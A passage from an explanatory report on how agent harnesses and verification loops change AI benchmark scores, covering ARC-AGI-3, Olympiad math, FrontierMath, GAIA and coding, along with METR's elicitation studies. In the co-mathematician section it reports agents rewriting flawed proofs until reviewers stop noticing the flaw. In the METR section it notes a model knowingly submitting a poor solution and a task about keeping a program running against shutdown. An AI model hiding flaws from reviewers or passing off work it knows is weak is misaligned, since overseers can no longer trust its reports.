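| High | 54.8% ($740) | 99.9% ($342) |
| Low | 17.5% ($694) | 98.0% ($387) |
| None | 35.2% ($905) | 96.7% ($426) |

ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model's private reasoning disappears after each action, and only the notes in its visible reply carry over to later turns. The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning from one request to the next. Like Codex, it also uses compaction, which shortens a long history.

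OpenAI had already shown the effect of these two features on an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both features switched on. With the features on, it also produced a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again at each turn. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

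OpenAI did not publish separate results for the two features. In the bottom row of the Astra table, the score still rose by more than 60 points, although there was little private reasoning to keep if "none" really switches it off. This suggests handling the long history well accounts for much of the difference. It fits Lencevicius's small experiment with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where summarising old turns closed most of the gap.

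The 37-point difference between Astra's headline scores reflects a large elicitation gap in the Standard score, which ARC Prize accepts in order to compare companies' models on equal terms. The difference is not a gain over time, because both harnesses existed when OpenAI released the model and nobody improved anything between the two measurements. It is also not scaffolding overhang, which is measured from the best harness available at release. Astra already scored 99.9% on these games with that harness, so better software could add almost nothing.

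The 62.7% score indicates how well Astra plays when it must decide for itself what to write down, and it can fairly be compared with other models' Standard scores. The 99.9% score indicates what a customer can get from Astra with the context features OpenAI built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison attributed the effect of the harness to the new model. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

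### Whether a puzzle harness helps elsewhere

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's test, described earlier, provides the most direct evidence on whether such gains generalise. A hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one unfamiliar game but left it at 0% on another. An average over all the games would be stronger evidence than these two results.

Retained reasoning and compaction are a better example of a general gain, because OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent and did not design them for puzzles. The systems built for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 depend much more on the puzzle format. Land designed his harness for ARC-AGI-2, and it also scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.40 per puzzle, but both benchmarks require the same kind of answer. Few jobs outside them come with several solved examples that follow exactly the same rule. ARC Prize describes the refinement harnesses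 it has seen as domain-specific, and expects general versions to work only where a reliable feedback signal is available.

A model may be able to write the game-specific parts of a harness itself, without help from a person who knows the game. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a general harness that lets the model write and run code while it plays. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

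## Mathematics: verification loops around existing models

Unlike an ARC-AGI puzzle, a proof written in ordinary language comes with no solved examples to test it against. Unless someone translates the proof into a formal language for a proof checker, a harness generally has to rely on a model to judge whether it is correct. Even so, harnesses in which a model writes, criticises and corrects its own mathematics have produced some of the largest gains on record.

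### The Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems over two days and requires a full proof for each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tried that year's problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their harness has six steps:

1. The model drafts a proof. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tells the model to admit when it has only a partial result.
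2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate call, the same model acts as the verifier. It goes through the proof line by line and reports faults without fixing them. It must label each one a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete.
4. An optional call deletes any complaints that are mistaken.
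5. The model corrects the proof, and the harness goes back to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times out of five. It gives up if serious faults persist.

Repeating the check helps only if the verifier's mistakes vary from one pass to the next. If the mistakes are independent, a verifier that misses a given error 30% of the time will miss it five times in a row in only 0.24% of cases. But Iyengar found that language models often miss the same errors, so the true figure is probably higher. The rule can also delay sound proofs. If the verifier wrongly objects to a sound proof on 10% of passes, then on the same assumption 41% of sound proofs will fail at least one of the five checks. Huang and Yang say their verifier seldom missed critical errors and sometimes complained about trivial gaps, but they did not measure how often.

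The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. The scores for the models alone come from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on new contests and, according to *MathArena* (2025), publishes its code and the models' responses. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions to each IMO problem and choose the best one for human graders.

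| Contest | Model | Model alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO 2025 | Grok 4 | 21.4% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMO 2025 | GPT-5 | 38.1% (best of 32) | 5 of 6 problems |
| IMC 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.7% | 94.5% |

All three models failed on the sixth problem. Gemini's attempt rested on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid.

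### What the Olympiad comparison held fixed

Each model's weights were the same with and without the pipeline, and Huang and Yang switched off web search, code and all other tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 came out before the contest, so the problems could not have been in their training data. GPT-5 came out afterwards, but any advantage from its later release would also have raised its score without the pipeline.

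The amount of computation was not fixed, so the pipeline may have used less than the baseline or far more. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens on reasoning in one call, and its first drafts almost always used them all. Step 2 therefore works partly by giving the model another 32,768 tokens. If the first revised proof passes every check, a run takes only seven calls, far fewer than the 32 attempts in MathArena's test. But each correction adds calls, and Huang and Yang say only that they ran the whole procedure "some number of times".

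The first version also gave Gemini hints on two problems, suggesting induction for one and analytic geometry for the other. Huang and Yang later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and still obtained proofs of both, though this took more computation. The runs with Grok 4 and GPT-5 used no hints.

Grading is a bigger weakness. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces remarks in which the pipeline's developers say that they checked the solutions carefully themselves and that an automatic version of the agent was still to come. They have since published the proofs and the code for anyone to check. But the result still shows only that the pipeline can produce five correct proofs, not how often it does.

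The last row of the table is better evidence, because Huang and Yang did not run the test and could not have tuned the pipeline to its problems. MathArena ran the public code on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition (IMC), a contest for university students that took place after the code's release. With the pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.5% of the marks instead of 42.3%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among 434 human contestants. The comparison still does not separate the effect of the loop from that of its extra model calls, because the baseline was the model alone.

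The IMC result also qualifies the earlier finding that models correct their own reasoning poorly without outside feedback, since this pipeline has none. Newer models may be better at finding faults, or it may help to use a separate call only for that.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI released in 2025. Epoch AI flew thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write the problems. One of the mathematicians recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that each problem had to be one that a professional might work on or give to an advanced postdoc. The original set has 50 problems, and Epoch AI keeps 48 of them private. A script checks the final answer, so a system can score without giving a proof.

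*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% in Epoch AI's standard harness. Google had released the model less than three months earlier, and the system uses no special training.

The system has a project coordinator that talks to the user, sets goals and assigns each goal to a workstream with its own coordinator. The workstream coordinators call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents share a file system that keeps a record of failed attempts, so agents in later workstreams can learn from them. Ordinary code prevents a coding agent from finishing until its tests pass and a reviewer agent approves the work. It also prevents a workstream from finishing until every reviewer has approved its report. If the reviewers keep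 withholding approval, the coordinator has to report the problem instead of claiming success.

Google designed the system for mathematicians to steer as it works. In one project, a reviewer agent rejected a proof, and the mathematician Marc Lackenby saw how to fill the gap, which settled an open question in group theory. For the benchmark, the developers removed the opening conversation and set a limit of 48 hours per problem. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers. The developers did not see the problems or the system's work on them.

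Zheng and colleagues also tested the system on 100 research problems of their own, where it beat single calls to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think. Three examples suggest which parts helped. On a tiling problem, the system turned the question into a long list of yes-or-no conditions and ran a standard solver on them, while the models alone attempted a much harder theoretical argument. On another problem, it looked up the exact statement of a theorem that the models alone had misapplied. On a third, reviewers caught logical errors similar to those the models made alone.

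The review loop can also go wrong. An agent that cannot repair an argument sometimes rewrites it until the reviewer no longer notices the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agree, and the argument gets worse with each revision. Hidden flaws cannot easily raise the FrontierMath score, because the script checks only the answer, but they are a good reason to use independent graders for written proofs.

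The 29-point gain is too large to be chance, but not all of it is scaffolding overhang. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the standard harness stops each Python program after 30 seconds, saves nothing between programs and ends the attempt at a million tokens. The co-mathematician had no token limit and could run long searches on several machines. Coding agents with persistent files were already on sale when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so existing software could probably have produced part of the gain on release day.

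Some of the system's agents also use Deep Think. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the current version of Deep Think is a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, not a separate model. If so, the weights did not change, and Deep Think counts as part of the extra inference compute.

### From 48% to 97.6% on a different set

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. This is about twice the score from four months earlier, but the problems had changed, so the two results are not directly comparable.

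Days after Google's result, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set, released on 12 June. Epoch AI repaired 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, two of them public. Up to 19 of the 48 problems in Google's test may therefore have been faulty, so a system could have lost marks for a correct answer.

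| Model or system | Original set | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | – |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only entry with a score on both the original and corrected sets. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists its corrected score as 27%, 8 points above the original, though the model did not change. The co-mathematician would probably score higher on the corrected set too, but nobody has published that result.

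The last four scores come from OpenAI's table, which gives each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some problems and solutions. There was no sign that this access had helped its earlier models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the original set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not.

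Even with these reservations, the newer models clearly overtook the harness. On the corrected set, Astra scored about 70 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, released less than seven months earlier. No correction to the co-mathematician's score could put it far ahead of Astra. Harnesses and models succeeded each other in a similar way on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

### A harness found with one model and used with others

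Huang and Yang's pipeline transferred well between models, though they tested it on only six problems. They developed it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it solved the same number of problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with a harness that looks up worked examples instead of checking proofs.

Their system has a coding agent write a harness, test it, read the full records of what went wrong and write a better one. For mathematics, the harness could search a library of more than 500,000 solved problems and paste the most useful solutions into the prompt. The agent produced 109 candidate harnesses using 250 practice problems, and the researchers picked one based on its practice score with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They then tested it on 200 new Olympiad-level problems, averaging three attempts at each.

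The harness raised the average score of five models from 34.1% to 38.8%. The paper calls all five "held-out", but one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, was used to help select the harness. The other four gained about 5 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.6 points for GPT-5.4 mini to 8.7 for GPT-5.4 nano. GPT-OSS-20B gained only 3 points, so there is no sign that the gains depended on the model used to choose the harness.

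Most of the gain came from the library, though. An ordinary keyword search of it averaged 37.5%, only 1.3 points below the automatically written harness. Comparing solutions by meaning, with five examples per prompt, gave 38.1%. The gains also come partly from outside knowledge, since the harness shows the model how someone solved a similar problem. They are therefore weaker evidence of unused ability than the Olympiad proofs, which the models wrote without reference material.

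### Unused ability or extra spending

The Olympiad proofs must have come from abilities the models already had, because the pipeline supplied only general instructions and, at first, two hints. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* similarly argues that public models already had much of the potential that Deep Think realised in that year's contests.

Drawing the ability out took computing time, however. Gemini also found the proofs without the two hints, but it had to search for longer. A verification loop helps largely by letting a model keep searching after a single call would have run out of tokens, and by giving it feedback on where the last attempt failed.

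Making more attempts without a verification loop seems to achieve less. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.6% on the IMO problems when the best of 32 attempts was chosen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but only eight different problems across both. The co-mathematician alone solved 23 problems, one more than all the earlier systems combined. It solved three that no earlier system had solved and missed two that at least one had.

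This evidence suggests that verification loops reveal models' abilities early, but that the inference is expensive and the harness determines how much a given budget achieves. Developers are now building these loops into their own products. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes Aletheia, a Google agent that uses Deep Think to generate, verify and revise proofs.

Nobody gave the bare models the same budget, so it is unknown how much of each gain came from the loop and how much from the spending. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each AI $300 per problem on a newer benchmark of 68 unsolved problems, and accepted only proofs that passed a formal checker. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Their test compares different AIs, but running one frozen model in several harnesses under the same limit would separate the effect of the loop from that of the spending.

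## Controlled comparisons on recent models

Several teams have run recent models on the same tasks in different harnesses. They did not hold spending equal, but most recorded it, so their results show how changing the harness affects both accuracy and cost. The effects varied widely. In one study, a better harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. In another, a better harness raised a model's accuracy by 28 percentage points. In a third, changing the harness altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one.

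### A hundredth of the cost

Gundlach and colleagues analysed results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers coding, web browsing, scientific work and other agent tasks. For each benchmark, the leaderboard typically runs each model in both a specialist harness for that benchmark and a generalist harness, in which the model does everything, even web searches, by writing Python code.

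For each harness, the researchers plotted the lowest cost at which any model reached a given accuracy. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of published papers, this cost sometimes differed between harnesses by a factor of 100. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the differences were irregular and less clear.

The researchers compare this saving with their own estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of AI performance about tenfold a year. At that rate, a harness that divides the cost by *F* saves as much as waiting log₁₀ *F* years for cheaper models. A factor of 100 is equivalent to two years, because prices would have to fall tenfold twice, and a factor of 3 is equivalent to slightly less than six months.

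Two years is at the high end because it comes from the strongest cases on the leaderboard. The comparison also doesn't hold the model fixed, since each curve combines all the models run in one harness. Part of the saving may therefore come from a cheap model in the specialist harness matching an accuracy that only an expensive model reached in the generalist one. The comparison is useful to a customer choosing a product, but it can overstate how much the harness helps a frozen model. The saving also depends on the baseline, and someone who already uses a good harness gains nothing by switching. Like a compute-equivalent gain, the saving is a one-off and applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured.

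Gundlach and colleagues also tested whether the model or the harness better explains why some agents are more accurate than others at the same price. Price and benchmark together accounted for 52% of the variation in accuracy, measured in log-odds. Adding the harness's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's.

The method probably favours harnesses, though. Most harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so the regression could fit each one's effect to that benchmark, while it had to give each model a single effect across all the benchmarks. Better models also tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes some of the differences between models.

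Some models did worse in the specialist harnesses. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web research and reading files, Hugging Face's Open Deep Research harness raised some models' scores and lowered others. SWE-agent also lowered some models' scores on bug fixing. Rankings changed with the harness too. Any two models had a 58% chance of keeping the same order on GAIA, barely above the 50% expected from random ordering.

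### Gaps of 3 to 28 points on web research

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the effect on accuracy more directly. The study was pre-registered, meaning that Starace published the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data. Five models attempted 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from its second level, with three attempts at each question in each of three harnesses:

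- **ReAct** is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- **Planner-actor-rater** has one model call write a plan, another carry it out with tools, and a third judge the answer and ask for more work if needed.
- **Planner-then-executor** writes a complete plan without using any tools, then hands it to a fresh model call that carries it out.

The table gives accuracy on Level 2 and the gap between the best and worst harness on both levels. It leaves out runs that failed because Anthropic's servers returned an error code the test software could not handle.

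| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap on Level 2 | Gap on Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% | 6 points | 4 points |

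The 28-point gap for Opus shrinks to 14 if the runs with server errors count as failures. That unfairly lowers the scores of the two planning harnesses, which did not cause the errors. But excluding those runs may inflate the harnesses' scores. The error occurred after the software had trimmed web addresses from a long history, so it was probably more common on hard questions.

The tools also differed. The ReAct harness had an interactive web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a text editor and a search tool, which used the model provider's own search where available. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. The planning harnesses had identical tools, and their Level 2 scores differed by 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku. So most of Opus's gap between ReAct and the planning harnesses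 may come from the way it searched the web.

Starace's statistical test found a strong interaction between harness and model, so the effect of a harness depends on the model. Differences in tools don't fully explain this interaction, because it also appeared between two harnesses with identical tools. Haiku did 26 points better with planner-actor-rater than with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did 11 points better with planner-then-executor. An average over the five models would hide both effects, and a developer who chose between the two harnesses by testing them on Haiku would pick the worse one for Gemini.

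Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this held on Level 1 but not on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. This is only weak evidence that strong models need elaborate harnesses, because the largest gaps all involve either ReAct's different tools or Haiku's poor results with planner-then-executor. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes, partly to control costs. A separate planning step may help less when a model can plan at length before it acts.

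More elaborate harnesses did not always make more tool calls. On Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 calls per attempt, planner-actor-rater 9 and planner-then-executor 6. For Gemini, planner-then-executor was the most accurate harness and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer compared with $0.41 for planner-actor-rater. These costs are estimated from token counts and may not match the providers' bills.

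### Similar pass rates on coding tasks

Studies of coding agents have generally found smaller differences in accuracy. For a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with nearly identical instructions and a 15-minute limit per task.

| Harness | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
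|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. The 40-fold difference in token use between Goose and OpenCode is doubtful. Goose's figures imply about 13,000 tokens per task with Qwen over an average of 18 turns, or fewer than 800 tokens a turn. An agent that resends its history at every step should use far more. In Liu and Han's tests, even the very light mini-SWE-agent sent about 1,400 tokens in its first call, before any history had built up. Goose reports only a single total, which may leave out much of the resent text.

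Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because Goose reports a total, though they list differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. OpenHands and OpenCode both include cached tokens in their totals, so comparing them is safer. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens per solved task as OpenHands with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax. Cached tokens are cheaper, so these ratios may not match the difference in cost.

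The small differences in accuracy need similar caution. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A test with 50 tasks therefore cannot show that two harnesses are equally good, and it can miss a gain as large as the one from SWE-agent to CodeR in 2024.

Liu and Han ran a larger experiment on SWE-bench Verified, with seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They also reran many of the combinations unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. In the median comparison, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, the same as a rerun, while changing the model altered 26%.

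Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, about 445 of which could be graded. On these tasks, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

The exceptions depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably in part because OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but less than 2 points higher on the rest.

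A difference between harnesses in a single run can also disappear with more data. On the easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, two of them were 3.4 points apart, a statistically significant gap. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

Costs varied more than accuracy, but by much less than a factor of 40. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 3.15 times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the easier tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 5% more than the cheapest. If prices fall tenfold a year, they would offset the first difference in about six months and the second in about a week.

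Claude Code's higher cost is partly due to the instructions and tool descriptions it sends with every call, which total about 16,600 tokens, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a harness that sends fewer tokens per call can still be expensive if the model needs more steps. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent cost slightly more.

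### Elaborate retrieval

A coding agent must find the relevant parts of a large project before it can fix anything, so a better search system might help. *ContextBench* (2026) tests this with tasks for which programmers marked the code that a fix requires. GPT-5 attempted 500 of these tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and in four more elaborate ones.

The elaborate harnesses were mostly worse at retrieving code. Prometheus, which searches a graph of how a project's code fits together, found 72% of the relevant files, compared with 68% for mini-SWE-agent. But only 34% of the files it retrieved were relevant, compared with 71%. The paper concludes that current designs may be over-engineered.

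That conclusion fits the retrieval scores better than the final results. Prometheus solved the most tasks, at 51.2%, while mini-SWE-agent solved 47.2% and Agentless the fewest, at 45.2%. Retrieving irrelevant files evidently did not stop Prometheus from fixing bugs, although its 4-point lead over mini-SWE-agent could be chance, given how much scores on a set of this size can vary between reruns. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. Four models run in mini-SWE-agent solved between 36.4% and 53.0% of the tasks, a range of almost 17 points, compared with 6 points across the five harnesses.

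### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared specialist harnesses with one generalist, and they note that the specialists would have looked even better against a baseline without tools. Liu and Han compared three finished products that could all already search, edit and run code. They also cite an experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A careless setup can therefore produce a larger gap than any in Starace's study.

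The kind of task probably matters too. A model with a shell can search a project, edit files and run tests, so a minimal harness gives a coding agent most of what it needs. An agent doing web research depends on the quality of its search tool, and a model cannot easily make up for a bad one. Liu and Han's other tests fit this explanation. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, which an agent can also do with files and code. The three harnesses scored within 2 points of one another on spreadsheets, and their ranking on data analysis changed between runs.

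Specialist harnesses have more potential to outperform a general one because developers can build knowledge of the task into the software. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may fit their benchmark too closely to work well elsewhere. General coding products cannot rely on such knowledge, and they offer the model similar basic actions, so it is less surprising that they solve similar numbers of tasks.

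Finally, the factors of 100 and 40 describe cost, which can differ greatly between two harnesses that solve the same number of tasks.

### Spread and overhang

These studies measure the *spread* between harnesses, which is the difference between a model's performance with the best and worst harnesses available at the same time. Scaffolding overhang counts only gains over the best harness available at the model's release, so a large spread is not evidence of a large overhang.

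If three harnesses score 40%, 50% and 60% with a newly released model, the spread is 20 points, but users can already get 60% by choosing the best one. If the best harness a year later scores 62%, outsiders have demonstrated an overhang of only 2 points. Starace's 28-point gap for Opus is a spread of this kind. All three designs in that comparison are simple enough that a programmer could have built them on the day the model came out, so the gap measures how many points a tester could lose by choosing a poor harness.

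A small spread in scores doesn't rule out an overhang either, because existing harnesses may share a weakness. In 2024, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover scored almost the same on SWE-bench Lite a month before CodeR overtook both.

Measuring overhang requires comparing harnesses from different dates. Gundlach and colleagues say they had too little data over time to tell whether harnesses are improving or how much more they could improve. Their factor of 100 therefore can't be used to predict how much cheaper next year's harness will make today's models.

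*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one frozen Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding harness designed for Qwen models. With each release, the model attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice.

The share of tasks solved varied between 23% and 39% across releases, with no significant trend, and one of the earliest releases had the highest score. Token use rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. Newer releases sent longer instructions and had 18% more exchanges with the model. One update, which included a rewrite of the search tools, raised token use by 52% and left the score unchanged at 26%.

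This is evidence against the idea that a model automatically gets better as its harness is updated, but weaker evidence about what a determined developer could achieve. Many of the changes, such as support for more languages, had little to do with fixing bugs. The releases also span only a few months, and 50 tasks are too few to rule out a modest improvement. A limit of ten minutes per task may have penalised newer versions for taking more turns.

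Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. On the 45 hard tasks, the old release came within one task of the current version, which solved 35 or 36. This suggests that a year of work on the harness before Opus 5 was released made little difference to the model's score. But an overhang would have to come from work done after the model's release.

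## How much agent ability developers leave unused at release

How much more outsiders can get from a model after its release depends on how much of its ability the developer has already drawn out. METR has tried several times to measure the ability left unused at release. It found almost none in some models and a good deal in another.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR ran its 2024 experiment, described earlier, to estimate roughly how much safety margin testers should leave for later improvements. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 (the training after the first large run) raised the model's score from 5% to 30%, and METR's work on the harness raised it to 38%.

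The 195 tasks came from 12 families. Web research and hard science questions each carried 20% of the weight, and rough numerical estimates carried 15%. The other tasks included repairing servers, building simple web services, and keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents, so tuning to the test cannot explain the last 8 points.

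METR ran the raw GPT-4 model and OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions in the same simple harness, with only a shell and Python. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different raw model. It then kept the June version and added tools to the harness for editing files, browsing, viewing images and structured reasoning.

OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did in the finished harness. Because METR's own 8-point gain was not statistically significant, the data are compatible with no gain, but also with a gain of about 16 points, which would be more than half of what post-training achieved. A higher token limit would probably not have changed the result, because the agents' success rates had levelled off before they reached it.

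METR gives two reasons why its estimates may be too high. It chose tasks it expected to show differences between these agents, and included some task families only after an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. This selection may have exaggerated the differences. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and the gain from post-training too large.

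Other choices may have made the estimates too low. Few of the tasks tested dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have trained the model less on these, which would leave more unused ability for others to draw out. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's commercial service, without access to the weights. It also skipped obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. These last two limitations affect the elicitation gap more than the scaffolding overhang, because further fine-tuning would change the weights.

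METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently for agent work, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

One objection to METR's tests is that companies with large engineering teams should build better harnesses than a research organisation. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls METR's harness "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex. It attributes much of the recent improvement in practical coding more to those two products than to better models.

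METR tested this objection in February 2026 by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a plain loop. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, a harness that uses one model call to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions, and several more to rate the proposals. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, while METR had not optimised its harnesses for any particular model family.

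To estimate how much of any difference could be chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the horizons, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Code had a longer horizon than METR's own harness in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex had a longer horizon than METR's harness in 14.5% of the samples, which favors METR's harness but is not statistically significant.

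METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that the reverse is true for GPT-5. Each product was therefore compared with the better of METR's two harnesses for that model. This gives METR's harnesses a slight advantage, but any tester can also try two simple harnesses and use the better one.

Token limits do not seem to explain the result either. Each model had the same budget in both harnesses, 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. The results for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by 8 million, so METR repeated that test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. METR also read the records of tasks on which the products did much worse than its own harnesses. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored those runs.

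A larger limitation of the comparison is that METR's agents work alone, while people who use Claude Code or Codex often check the agent's work and reply to it. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as a prompt telling the agent not to give up early, could moderately improve the products' results. It is still unclear how much the products help a programmer who is present.

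METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version adapted to OpenAI's coding product, Codex. METR accepts that GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex, but doubts that the time horizon would more than double. Even a doubling would matter, since it equals four to seven months of progress at the rates METR has measured for new models.

An earlier test partly addresses this limitation. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model in the Codex line, and estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own harness and less than an hour in the Codex harness. METR did not run the two harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and the margin of error on the longer estimate runs from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. But the test gives no sign that METR would have gotten a much better result by using Codex instead of its own harness.

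### A larger gain with o1-preview

METR had a different experience in 2024 when it tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* summarises the test. METR received an early version on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September.

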